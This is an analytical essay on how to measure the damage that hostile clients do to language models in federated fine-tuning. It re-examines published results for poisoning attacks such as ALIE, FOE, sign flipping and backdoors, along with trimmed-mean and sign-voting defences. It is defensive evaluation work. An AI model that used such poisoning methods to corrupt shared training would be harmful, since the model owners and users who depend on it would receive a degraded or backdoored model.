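Federated training can score well below ordinary fine-tuning even without an attack. Cai, Chen and Zhu (2025), in *FeedSign*, fine-tuned OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter text-generating model, on eleven language tasks. Federated training in which honest clients each sent one number per step scored, on average, more than 7 points below ordinary centralised fine-tuning. A centralised run with the same kind of one-number steps scored only about 3 points below ordinary fine-tuning, but it took several times as many steps. Using ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline for an attack on the federated system would therefore count the 7-point gap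 as damage from the attack.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. Neto and colleagues list their RoBERTa-large results from federated fine-tuning without an attack next to the results of Malladi and colleagues, who used the same low-memory method in centralised fine-tuning.

| Task | Centralised | Federated, even data | Federated, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
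| SNLI | 83.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| TREC | 94.3 | 95.4 | 95.8 |

On SNLI and TREC, the federated model was more accurate than the centralised one. An attack that lowered accuracy by 1 point on uneven TREC data would therefore look like a half-point improvement if measured against the centralised baseline.

These results are odd because the federated runs apparently had less data. Malladi and colleagues used 512 examples per class, or 1,024 for SST-2 and 1,536 for SNLI, whereas Neto and colleagues describe 512 examples divided among all the clients. The federated runs also trained for at most 40,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for Malladi and colleagues. Averaging measurements from several clients makes each federated step less noisy, which may explain part of the result. Alternatively, the federated runs may have had 512 examples per class too. The hostile clients would then remove 384 SNLI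 examples instead of 128, which is still a quarter of the total.

### Percentage points and relative loss

A "drop of 50 percent" can mean 50 percentage points or half of the original accuracy. Baruch and colleagues write in their abstract that corrupting 20 percent of workers can degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50 percent. Their clean model scored 59.6 percent, so a loss of 50 points would leave 9.6 percent, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. A loss of half would leave about 30 percent, three times as good as guessing.

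The paper's reported drops must be percentages of the baseline accuracy, not percentage points, because the drop for Krum is 66 percent and the baseline is only 59.6 percent. The backdoor experiment confirms this. The paper describes a fall from 59.6 to 54.2 percent as a degradation of up to 9 percent, and the difference of 5.4 points is 9 percent of 59.6. Converting the paper's figures for the original ALIE experiment to percentage points gives the following.

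| Rule | Reported drop (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 32.8 | 26.8 |
| Bulyan | 52 | 28.6 | 31.0 |
| Krum | 66 | 20.3 | 39.3 |

A reader who reads the second column as percentage points will overestimate the damage by a factor of about 1.7. The difference shrinks as clean accuracy rises. A seven-point drop from a clean accuracy of 95 percent is a relative loss of 7.4 percent, so the two readings hardly differ for a well-tuned RoBERTa-large.

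When accuracy is high, reporting a small loss as a relative increase in errors makes it look large. If accuracy falls from 93 to 92 percent, it drops by 1 percentage point, or about 1 percent of its original value, but errors rise from 7 to 8 per hundred, an increase of 14 percent. All three figures are correct, but percentage points are the safest default because a reader who knows the baseline can calculate the other two figures from them.

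### The untuned model as a floor

Relative loss reaches 100% only when accuracy falls to zero. But a classifier that learns nothing still scores above zero, and a pretrained encoder with a good prompt scores far above zero even before fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues measured RoBERTa-large's accuracy before and after their low-memory fine-tuning. The last two columns show the loss that an attack would cause if it cancelled all the benefit of fine-tuning, first as a relative loss and then in percentage points.

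| Task | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Relative loss if the whole gain disappears (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 15 | 14.3 |
| SNLI | 50.2 | 83.0 | 40 | 32.8 |
| TREC | 32.0 | 94.3 | 66 | 62.3 |

Neither unit allows for the different starting points. A better measure is the share of the gain that the attack destroys:

share lost = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − untuned accuracy).

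The share of the fine-tuning gain lost to an attack is 0 if the attack has no effect and 1 if it cancels the clients' whole gain. Above 1, the fine-tuned model is less accurate than the original, and the server would do better to use the original. A loss of 7 points is about half of the gain on SST-2, a fifth on SNLI and a ninth on TREC. In the harshest SNLI test of Neto and colleagues, accuracy fell from 84.6 to 60.1 percent, which is a relative loss of 29 percent but removes 71 percent of the gain from fine-tuning.

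A network that starts from random weights has no pretrained skill, so the natural floor for its accuracy is random guessing. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Baruch and colleagues, the loss with Krum was 39.3 of the 49.6 points above that floor, or 79 percent.

Malladi and colleagues' untuned scores can be used for Egger and colleagues' federated experiments only if the relevant parts of the set-ups match. Egger and colleagues follow the same method, with the same model and the same three tasks. The disagreement over 512 examples doesn't affect these scores, since an untuned model has seen none of them, but the prompt and the test examples do. Gao and colleagues got 83.6 percent on SST-2 from the same untuned model, 4.6 points more than Malladi and colleagues. Malladi and colleagues used 1,000 test examples, which gives a standard error of only about 1.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't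 explain the difference. If clean accuracy is 93.3 percent, a loss of 1 point is 7 percent of the gain from fine-tuning when measured from the lower untuned score, and 10 percent when measured from the higher one. The two groups' SNLI and TREC scores agree to within a point.

The share also doesn't measure how much the errors matter to a user. Points are better for that, because seven more misclassified reviews in every hundred are the same nuisance whether fine-tuning had gained 14 points or 60.

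A more serious objection is that the share of the gain destroyed becomes unstable when fine-tuning gains little. Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a much smaller model, with five clients and plain averaging, and had one client send random numbers. On RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the untuned model scored 53.0 percent, the clean run 55.7 and the attacked run 52.1. The attack destroyed 133 percent of the gain, but the loss was only 3.6 points, and the attacked score had a standard deviation of 3.2 points over five runs.

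On COPA, where the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, fine-tuning without an attacker lowered accuracy from 69.0 to 63.2 percent. The attacked run scored higher than the clean one, at 64.8. Both the loss and the gain are negative, so dividing the loss by the gain gives a share lost of 28 percent, even though the attack did no measurable damage. The share is therefore worth reporting only when the clean run beats the untuned model by several times the error in the scores. On RoBERTa-large, SNLI and TREC meet this condition easily, while SST-2 meets it by a much smaller margin.

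## RoBERTa-large fine-tuned with and without attacks

Egger and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2, SNLI and TREC with twelve clients, three of them hostile, and compared runs under four attacks with an unattacked run. The most damaging attack lowered accuracy by about 1 point on SST-2 and 7 to 8 points on SNLI and TREC. These gaps are specific to one fine-tuning method, which limits what an attacker can do more than ordinary federated training does.

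### One number per client per round

Their method, CYBER-0, builds on the low-memory technique of Malladi and colleagues, known as zero-order fine-tuning. A round has four steps:

1. The server and the clients feed a shared seed and the round number into the same random number generator. They all obtain the same direction z, which has one entry per parameter.
2. Each client measures its error F at w + μz and at w − μz, where w is the current model and μ is 0.001. It sends the server the slope, s = [F(w + μz) − F(w − μz)] / 2μ.
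3. The server takes the trimmed mean of the twelve slopes and broadcasts the result, R.
4. Everyone changes the model from w to w − ηRz, where the step size η is one millionth.

If a client's error is 0.502 on the +z side and 0.498 on the −z side, its slope is 0.004/0.002 = 2. The error rises along z, so this client votes for a step in the opposite direction.

The slope is close to g · z, the inner product of the client's gradient g with the direction z. The entries of z are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of (g · z)z over all directions is g itself. Over many rounds, the model therefore moves along the gradient, even though nobody computes it. Each step is mostly noise, but Cai and colleagues explain that fine-tuning still works because the error of a well-trained model curves sharply in only a few directions, so random movement in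 the others does little harm.

A client uploads 20,000 numbers over 20,000 rounds, far fewer than the 355 million in a single ordinary update of RoBERTa-large.

The method also limits sabotage, because a hostile client chooses only one number and not the direction in which the model moves. The trimmed mean then keeps R between the lowest and highest honest slopes. Neto and colleagues suggest that this restriction helps explain the method's robustness, but they could not test the idea on RoBERTa-large because the robust methods that use ordinary gradients ran out of GPU memory. The gaps below are therefore not direct evidence about ordinary federated fine-tuning, where an attacker can change every parameter separately.

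The mathematical guarantee does not cover these experiments either. Egger and colleagues prove that training converges under attack if the clients measure enough directions in each round, at least

64 · ln(2(h − 1)TK/Δ),

where h is the number of honest clients, T the number of rounds, K the number of steps a client takes per round, and Δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With nine honest clients, 20,000 rounds, one step per round and Δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,000 directions. The experiments used one.

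### The set-up

The clients shared 512 training examples and trained for 20,000 rounds, or 40,000 on TREC. Egger and colleagues used an i.i.d. data split and a moderately uneven one (α = 1), and ran every combination of task, attack and split with three random seeds.

Clients computed their gradients on batches of 64 examples. If the clients hold 512 examples in total, most honest clients have fewer than 64 and would use all their data in every round, so their gradients would differ only because their examples differ.

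The hostile clients used optimised ALIE, optimised FOE, sign flipping or the tailored trimmed-mean attack. Egger and colleagues ran label flipping on MNIST but not on the language tasks, so they did not measure how mislabelled text affects RoBERTa-large.

The baseline is probably plain averaging, since Egger and colleagues describe the average as a common choice when all clients are honest.

### Accuracies and gaps

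Each figure is the average, over the three runs, of the highest accuracy each run reached during training, given with the standard deviation between runs. The first table is for uneven data (α = 1).

| Task | No attack | ALIE | FOE | Sign flipping | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 93.3 ± 0.4 | 91.7 ± 1.5 | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.1 ± 1.2 |
| SNLI | 84.3 ± 0.2 | 80.8 ± 1.4 | 78.4 ± 2.1 | 76.1 ± 1.0 | 80.0 ± 0.7 |
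| TREC | 94.7 ± 0.7 | 93.3 ± 1.2 | 91.7 ± 1.0 | 87.7 ± 2.9 | 92.2 ± 1.1 |

The i.i.d. split gave these results:

| Task | No attack | ALIE | FOE | Sign flipping | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.9 ± 0.6 | 93.0 ± 0.4 | 91.6 ± 0.2 | 91.9 ± 0.1 | 92.1 ± 0.6 |
| SNLI | 84.9 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.7 ± 1.0 | 79.6 ± 0.9 |
| TREC | 95.6 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.3 | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 90.5 ± 0.8 | 91.4 ± 1.9 |

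Subtracting each attacked score from the unattacked score in the same row gives the accuracy gaps, in percentage points.

| Task | Split | ALIE | FOE | Sign flipping | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | α = 1 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| SST-2 | i.i.d. | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| SNLI | α = 1 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| SNLI | i.i.d. | 1.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| TREC | α = 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
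| TREC | i.i.d. | 0.1 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

On SST-2, the model under ALIE scored slightly higher than the baseline on both splits. The difference of 0.4 points over three runs may well be chance, so it isn't evidence that the attack helps.

SST-2 lost far fewer points than the other tasks, but it had also gained the least from fine-tuning. Measured from the untuned scores of Malladi and colleagues, the worst attack at α = 1 erased about 9 percent of the gain from fine-tuning on SST-2, 11 percent on TREC and 24 percent on SNLI. SST-2 and TREC therefore suffered about equally by this measure, although TREC lost five times as many points. (With the higher untuned score that Gao and colleagues found for SST-2, its share rises to 14 percent.) SNLI lost the most by both measures. The loss on TREC is still considerable for someone who uses the classifier, since its errors more than double, from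 5.3 to 12.3 per hundred questions.

As on MNIST, the defence and the missing data can have lowered accuracy by no more than the gap under ALIE, unless ALIE improved the model. On TREC with i.i.d. data, that gap is 0.1 points, so the forged gradients caused nearly all of the 7.1-point loss under FOE. On SNLI at α = 1, the gap is 3.5 points, so the forged gradients caused at least 4.7 of the 8.2 points lost under sign flipping. The defence or the missing data could have caused some or all of the rest.

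These figures come from the preprint that Egger and colleagues submitted on 31 January 2025, whose record lists no revision. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar renamed the method FedByZO in their paper for that year's ICML conference, *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, but the abstract is otherwise the same.

### FOE or sign flipping

In Egger and colleagues' table for uneven data, sign flipping has the lowest score on all three tasks, and its gap on TREC is more than twice that of FOE. This contradicts their claim that FOE is clearly the most challenging attack, for which they refer to accuracy curves for TREC with the same split. With i.i.d. data, FOE does have the lowest score on every task.

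The curves and the table could both be right. The table records each run's highest accuracy, and accuracy can still peak once even if an attack keeps it low for most of the run. A mix-up is also possible, because the passage cites the table of i.i.d. results while describing the uneven split. The passage's summary, a loss of about one percent on SST-2 and 7 to 8 percent on the other tasks, fits both tables, so it does not show which explanation is correct.

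FOE should be at least as strong as sign flipping. When the server takes a trimmed mean of single numbers, an attacker who reverses the honest average can always choose a larger multiplier than sign flipping uses, and increasing the multiplier never reduces how far the result moves. But the search used in FOE maximizes only the distance moved, regardless of direction. Suppose six honest clients send a slope of 2 and three send −1, for an average of 1. Hostile values below the honest range lower the trimmed mean to 0.5, while hostile values above it raise the trimmed mean to 2. A search that allowed multipliers of either sign would choose the second change because it is larger, and the model would take a bigger step in the right direction, whereas sign flipping would lower the result to 0.5.

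Lopsided slopes like these should be more common when clients hold different mixes of labels. That would explain why, on SNLI and TREC, FOE did less damage at α = 1 than with i.i.d. data, while sign flipping did more. This is a conjecture, because Egger and colleagues don't give the range of multipliers they searched.

The tailored attack did less harm than FOE in all six rows, as expected, because it copies an honest value instead of using one more extreme than every honest value.

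### Why ALIE does so little here

ALIE had the smallest gap in every row. Egger and colleagues do not explain why, but the result is consistent with the idea that ALIE's pushes along random directions largely cancel each other out.

In the example with honest slopes of 1 to 9, which average 5, three hostile clients that push upwards as hard as they can raise the trimmed mean to 6.5. The random direction was equally likely to be −z, which would have made the honest slopes −1 to −9. The same upward push would then give −3.5, which moves the model as far as 3.5 along z. Since 6.5 and 3.5 average 5, ALIE does not reduce the average step over many rounds in this example. An attack that reverses the honest average pushes down in the first case and up in the second, which reduces the step to 3.5 both times.

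The same argument works in general. Let s be the honest average slope, and let c be the amount by which the attacker can shift the server's result. A step of ηR along the chosen direction lowers the error by about ηRs. Over random directions, s averages zero, s² averages ‖g‖² (the squared length of the gradient), and |s| averages about 0.8‖g‖. This gives the following average progress per round.

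| Attack | Server's result R | Average fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| None | s | η‖g‖² |
| ALIE | s + c | η‖g‖² |
| Reversal | s moved by c towards the opposite sign | η(‖g‖² − 0.8c‖g‖) |

ALIE leaves average progress unchanged but makes the steps noisier, since the average of R² grows from ‖g‖² to ‖g‖² + c². With a step size of one millionth, the extra noise has little effect until the gradient is small. Reversal slows learning from the start and stops it once ‖g‖ falls to 0.8c.

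How large c can be depends on how much the honest slopes differ. Uneven data makes them differ more, which makes ALIE's noise worse. This fits ALIE's larger gaps at α = 1 on SNLI and TREC. But trimming also does more harm when data is uneven, which could produce the same pattern. A direct test would be to aim ALIE's offset against the honest average in every round, as El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did in their image experiments. If this explanation is right, the aimed version should do about as much damage as FOE.

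ALIE is a poor test of defences in this setting. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Egger and Bitar (2025) use cryptography to hide individual updates from the server, which sees only the distances between them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 under ALIE and found that Krum and Multi-Krum did about as well as the trimmed mean when the server mixed updates first. But ALIE is the mildest of the four attacks, SST-2 is the task that had the smallest gaps, and their plot includes no run without an attack for comparison.

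### More hostile clients and more uneven data

Egger and colleagues also varied the number of clients on SST-2 under FOE, with much more uneven data (α = 0.1). The last column gives κ, the trimmed mean's worst-case error relative to the spread of the honest updates, calculated with the formula of Allouah and colleagues.

| Clients | Hostile | Accuracy (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 86 ± 2 | 4.5 |
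| 12 | 3 | 87 ± 6 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 89 ± 2 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 8 | 87 ± 3 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 90 ± 1 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 6 | 78 ± 5 | 22.5 |

A quarter of the clients are hostile in each of the first four rows. Accuracy rises by 3 points between 8 and 16 clients and then falls by 2, and all of these differences are within the variation between runs. These results hardly support Egger and colleagues' conclusion that robustness increases with the number of clients.

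The share of hostile clients matters far more. With six of sixteen clients hostile, accuracy fell to 78 percent, about the same as the 79.0 percent that Malladi and colleagues measured before any fine-tuning. In that run, the trimmed mean discarded the six highest and six lowest slopes and averaged the remaining four, and its κ was five times as large as with four hostile clients.

Every run in this study includes an attack, so the accuracy loss can't be measured directly. It can be estimated roughly for SST-2, where the unattacked score hardly depends on the split. That score was 92.9 percent both with i.i.d. data and at α = 1, and Neto and colleagues got 93.1 percent when different clients held different labels. If it is also about 93 percent at α = 0.1, then FOE with two hostile clients out of eight lowered accuracy by about 7 points. With three out of twelve, the loss would be about 6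 points, compared with 1.2 at α = 1. The small gap on SST-2 in the main results would then be due in large part to the mild split. Some of those 6 or 7 points may come from the trimmed mean itself, and measuring how many would require a run with the trimmed mean and no attacker.

Two other settings affect how often clients must communicate. Clients can measure several directions per round and train for fewer rounds. With the total fixed at 20,000 directions, accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent whether clients measured one, two, four or eight per round. Clients can also take several steps on their own data before reporting. Five steps per round made no difference, but ten lowered accuracy from 86 to 81 percent, perhaps because each client's copy of the model drifts towards that client's labels.

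### A harsher split in the 2024 version

The largest gaps reported for RoBERTa-large under this method come from the preliminary version of the work. Neto and colleagues used only the tailored attack, which they call Full Knowledge. Their uneven split gave each client its own set of labels, so a client might hold only one or two kinds of question. Two of the eight clients were hostile for SST-2, and three of the twelve were hostile for the other tasks. The last column gives the gap Egger and colleagues found for the same attack, with i.i.d. data in the "even" rows and α = 1 in the "uneven" rows.

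| Task | Split | No attack | Attacked | Gap | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | even | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| SST-2 | uneven | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| SNLI | even | 84.8 | 80.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| SNLI | uneven | 84.6 | 60.1 | 24.5 | 4.3 |
| TREC | even | 95.4 | 92.1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| TREC | uneven | 95.8 | 78.2 | 17.6 | 2.5 |

When data is split evenly across clients, the accuracy of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned with and without attacks differs by at most one point. The gap is much larger when the data is split unevenly. The same attack lowered accuracy on SNLI by 24.5 points when clients held separate sets of labels and by 4.3 points at α = 1. On TREC, it lowered accuracy by 17.6 and 2.5 points, respectively.

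Egger and colleagues write that uneven data does not significantly affect their method. That holds at α = 1, where most clients still have some examples of most classes, but the 2024 results contradict it for more uneven splits. Neto and colleagues attribute their drop to the difficulty of telling a malicious slope from an honest but unusual one, so the trimmed mean may have discarded the slopes from the few clients that held a class. A model that never predicted one of SNLI's three classes could score at most about 67 percent, so 60.1 percent is consistent with this explanation, though other failures could produce the same figure. The later version tested α = 0.1 only on SST-2, where uneven data had done almost no harm in 2024.

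SST-2 may have escaped because it has only two labels. Each of the eight clients could hold only positive reviews, only negative reviews, or both, so several must have had the same set of labels. Several honest clients therefore trained on each kind of review, and trimming was less likely to exclude them all.

Neto and colleagues also found that local steps had little effect on accuracy on SST-2. Accuracy under attack was 92.4 percent with 100 steps between reports and 92.7 percent with one step. Egger and colleagues saw an accuracy loss at ten steps, but this was under FOE at α = 0.1, so either the attack or the data split could be responsible.

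### Voting on the sign

FeedSign, Cai and colleagues' method, shrinks the message further. Each client sends only the sign of its slope, a single bit, and the server uses a majority vote to decide whether the model moves a fixed distance along the random direction or against it. No client can send an extreme value, so the server needs no trimming, and the worst a hostile client can do is vote the wrong way every time.

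Suppose each honest client gets the sign wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, because it uses only a few examples. A majority vote among five honest clients is then wrong in 16 percent of rounds. If one of the five instead always votes for the wrong sign, the majority is wrong in 35 percent of rounds. Each wrong step cancels a right one, so net progress falls from 67 steps per hundred rounds to 30. The model can still reach the same point, but it needs about twice as many rounds.

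Cai and colleagues compared voting with undefended averaging on OPT-125M when one of five clients was hostile. The table shows three of their eleven tasks. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage and is scored by F1 instead of accuracy.

| Task | Untuned | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attacked | Voting, no attack | Voting, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
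| SQuAD | 9.5 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 42.8 |
| DROP | 4.4 | 17.2 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 14.2 |

Over all eleven tasks, the attack lowered mean accuracy by 2.8 points with averaging and 1.4 with voting. This is weaker evidence for voting than it seems, because the two methods faced different attacks. The hostile client reversed its vote under FeedSign but sent random numbers to the averaging server. Random numbers, like ALIE's offset, have no fixed relation to the direction of improvement. They can do great harm to an average only because their size is unlimited, and a trimmed mean would remove that advantage. Cai and colleagues did not include a trimmed mean in the comparison, so their results show that voting beats having no defence, but not that it beats CYBER-0.

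They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, but only with honest clients and 16 examples per class. Voting reached 89.9 percent on SST-2, 70.6 on SNLI and 78.4 on TREC. The TREC score is 17 points below the unattacked i.i.d. result of Egger and colleagues, a larger difference than any attack in their tables produced. Much of the difference probably comes from the smaller training set, since TREC's six classes supply only 96 examples. Comparing an attacked run from one of these papers with a clean run from the other would mostly measure the effect of the amount of data.

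## From accuracy curves to a gap that exceeds chance

The 7-point loss on TREC summarizes the gap between two accuracy curves, one from clean runs and one from attacked runs. Its size depends on which points of the curves a paper compares, and also on chance, because repeating the runs would give somewhat different curves.

### One pair of curves, several gaps

Suppose a server tests the shared model every 1,000 rounds. The accuracies below are invented, in percent, and change steadily between the rounds shown.

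| Round | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 72 | 66 |
| 6,000 | 80 | 74 |
| 8,000 | 84 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 86 | 84 |
| 12,000 | 88 | 86 |
| 14,000 | 89 | 83 |
| 16,000 | 90 | 76 |
| 18,000 | 90 | 70 |
| 19,000 | 91 | 62 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 66 |

The attacked run nearly keeps up until round 12,000 and then collapses. A paper could summarise the two runs in at least four ways.

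| Summary | Clean | Attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best round | 91 | 86 | 5 points |
| Final round | 90 | 66 | 24 points |
| Average of the last tenth | 90.5 | 64 | 26.5 points |
| First round at 80 percent | 6,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 rounds |

By its best round, the attack costs 5 points. A server that uses the model it has at the end loses 24.

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, report the same pattern in real training runs. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, six of which flipped their labels. Their server keeps a few clean images, computes a gradient from them, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point the same way. Unlike any trimmed mean, it can therefore cope with a hostile majority. The table shows how accuracy over 100 rounds depended on the number of clean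 images.

| Clean images on the server | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.4 | 68.3 |
| 500 | 84.1 | 67.4 |
| 1,000 | 83.9 | 62.2 |
| 1,500 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 | 83.8 | 83.8 |

Judged by the best round, the number of images makes no difference. Judged by the final round, a server with 1,000 images does 21 points worse than one with 1,500. A final score is a single test, though, and one unlucky round would produce the same figures as a lasting collapse. (The paper is also inconsistent here, since its text gives 91.3 percent for the run with 1,500 images.)

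### The trouble with the best round

Baruch and colleagues, like Egger and colleagues, report the highest accuracy that each run reached. This can be justified because a server can save the model after every test and use the best one, so a late collapse does no harm. But the server then needs clean validation data to find the best round, and Egger and colleagues do not describe a validation set separate from the data used to compute the reported accuracies.

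If a researcher picks the round with the highest test accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high, because a round can score highest partly through luck. Suppose accuracy has levelled off and the server tests the model 20 more times, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.9 points too high.

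This bias cancels out of the gap if both runs fluctuate equally, but attacks can make training less steady. If the attacked run fluctuates by 2 points and the clean run by 0.5, the attacked run's best score is about 3.7 points too high and the gap is 2.8 points too small. The actual bias would be smaller, because successive tests of one model are not fully independent. Reporting the best round therefore tends to make a defence look better than it is under the attacks that destabilise training most. Choosing the round on validation data, separately for the clean and the attacked run, and reporting the test accuracy of that round avoids this bias.

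### Averaging the last tenth

Chen and colleagues replace the single round with an average over the last tenth of training. Let d(t) be the clean accuracy minus the attacked accuracy in round t, and let m be a tenth of the number of rounds. Their two measures are

D = (1/m) · Σ d(t),

variability = √[(1/m) · Σ (d(t) − D)²],

where both sums run over the last m rounds. They call the second measure a variance, although the square root makes it a standard deviation. In the invented example, the last two gaps are 29 and 24 points, so D is 26.5 and the variability is 2.5.

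The formula, which Chen and colleagues write out for the backdoor success rate, needs a small correction before anyone programs it. It sums over m + 1 rounds, from 0.9T to T, but divides by m. In a run of 500 rounds, a backdoor that always worked would have a success rate of 102 percent.

A large variability suggests that the gap has not settled. It does not measure how much the gap would change in a new run, because all the rounds come from the same run. Dividing it by √m does not give a valid standard error either, because each round's model differs only slightly from the one before. If the deviations in neighbouring rounds have a correlation of 0.9, 50 rounds provide about as much information as two or three independent ones.

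Chen and colleagues trained TinyBERT, a small relative of BERT, for 500 rounds on IMDB film reviews and AG-News. Their software includes ALIE, FOE, sign flipping and label flipping, which aim to reduce accuracy. They provide a measure of accuracy loss under these attacks, but they left out the results as incomplete and published only those for backdoors. Several backdoors kept a high success rate through the last tenth of training on both datasets, and the stronger ones did so with comparatively little loss of ordinary accuracy. The swings between rounds were more of a problem on images and tabular data.

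### Attacks that cost rounds

An attack can also delay training, which matters when every round takes time and bandwidth. Shestakov and colleagues counted the rounds their image network needed to reach 80 percent accuracy. Clients in these runs compressed their gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves the angles between them, so the server could still compare their directions. The table shows results for messages half the full size, and best accuracy is the highest reached within 200 rounds.

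| Attack | Hostile clients | Rounds to 80% | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 41 | 91.0 |
| Label flipping | 6 of 10 | 57 | 86.2 |
| Sign flipping | 6 of 10 | 46 | 87.8 |
| FOE | 7 of 10 | 48 | 82.7 |

Label flipping raised the number of rounds by 39 percent and lowered the best accuracy by 4.8 points. FOE caused less delay but a larger drop in accuracy, so the two measures rank the attacks differently.

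Each of these figures comes from a single seed, but Shestakov and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other message sizes, which gives some idea of how reliable the figures are. The loss under label flipping is stable, between 3.6 and 4.8 points at all five sizes. The loss under FOE is 8.3 points in the table but between 3.1 and 4.6 at the other sizes, so the larger loss in the table may be due to chance. The delay under label flipping was 15 to 17 rounds at four of the sizes, but with the smallest messages, the attacked run reached 80 percent two rounds before the clean one.

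Counting rounds also fails when a run never reaches the target. In another test with the same defence, accuracy under ALIE peaked at 53.9 percent, so there is no round count for a target of 60 percent. If a researcher averages only the runs that reach the target, the worst runs are left out and the attack looks milder. For plain averaging under sign flipping, the same comparison reports a best accuracy of 33.1 percent and also a count of the uploads needed to reach 60 percent, which cannot both be right.

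An accuracy gap can also arise because the poisoned model learns more slowly than the clean one, as in the fitting phase of training on wrong labels. A comparison can rule out this delay only if both curves have levelled off.

### Would new seeds give the same gap?

Federated fine-tuning involves many random choices, such as which examples go to which client and which directions the clients measure. A seed can fix all of them. The means and standard deviations that Egger and colleagues published for their three seeds are enough for a rough significance test. Welch's t statistic divides the gap by its standard error:

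t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s²/3 + u²/3),

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the clean runs, and ȳ and u are those of the attacked runs. For SST-2 under sign flipping on the moderately uneven split (α = 1), the clean runs scored 92.9 ± 0.1 and the attacked runs 91.6 ± 0.5. The standard error is √(0.01/3 + 0.25/3) = 0.29, and t is 1.3/0.29 = 4.4.

A t of about 2 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level if there were dozens of runs. With only three runs on each side, the standard deviations are uncertain, and the test accounts for this through the "degrees of freedom". These comparisons have at most four degrees of freedom, and most have only about two because one group varies much more than the other. With about two, the threshold for t rises to about 4. In the table, p is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true gap were zero.

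| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | t | p | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sign flipping, α = 1 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 4.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 to 2.5 |
| SST-2, FOE, α = 1 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.4 | 0.30 | −2.5 to 4.9 |
| SNLI, sign flipping, α = 1 | 8.2 | 0.59 | 13.9 | 0.004 | 5.8 to 10.6 |
| TREC, sign flipping, α = 1 | 7.0 | 1.72 | 4.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 to 13.7 |
| TREC, FOE, i.i.d. | 7.1 | 0.57 | 12.5 | 0.002 | 5.2 to 9.0 |

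The SNLI gap clearly exceeds the variation between seeds, and so does the TREC gap under FOE. On SST-2, the two attacks produce gaps of nearly the same size, but the FOE gap is less certain because the FOE runs varied three times as much as the sign-flipping runs. The 7.0-point gap under sign flipping on TREC is hardly more certain than the 1.3-point gap on SST-2. Sign flipping probably lowers accuracy on TREC, but the true loss could be anything from negligible to almost 14 points.

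These calculations assume that the runs are independent and their scores normally distributed, which is doubtful for maxima. They also assume that the published standard deviations were calculated by dividing by n − 1, which is 2 here. Some software divides by n instead, and if Egger and colleagues did so, t for SST-2 under sign flipping falls from 4.4 to 3.6 and is no longer significant. Because the published figures for that comparison are rounded, they are compatible with any t from about 3.6 to 5.4.

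In *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) recommend checking whether the scores are normally distributed and, if they fail the check, using a test that does not assume normality. Three runs are too few for either step. With three clean and three attacked runs, a test that uses only the ranking of the scores can't give a p-value below 0.10, even when every clean run beats every attacked one, because 2 of the 20 possible orderings are that extreme. With four of each, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

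The other SST-2 rows give some further evidence of a small but real loss. Under FOE, sign flipping and the tailored attack, the gap was between 0.8 and 1.3 points on both splits. These six gaps are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because the three attacks on each split share the same three clean runs, and a baseline that was high by chance would raise all three gaps.

### How much seeds matter

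Poisoning also does damage by making accuracy vary more between seeds. At α = 1, all twelve of Egger and colleagues' attacked results had a larger standard deviation than the clean result for the same task. On TREC, sign flipping raised it from 0.7 points to 2.9. Someone who fine-tunes a model once gets a single run, not the average, so their accuracy may be several points below the published mean.

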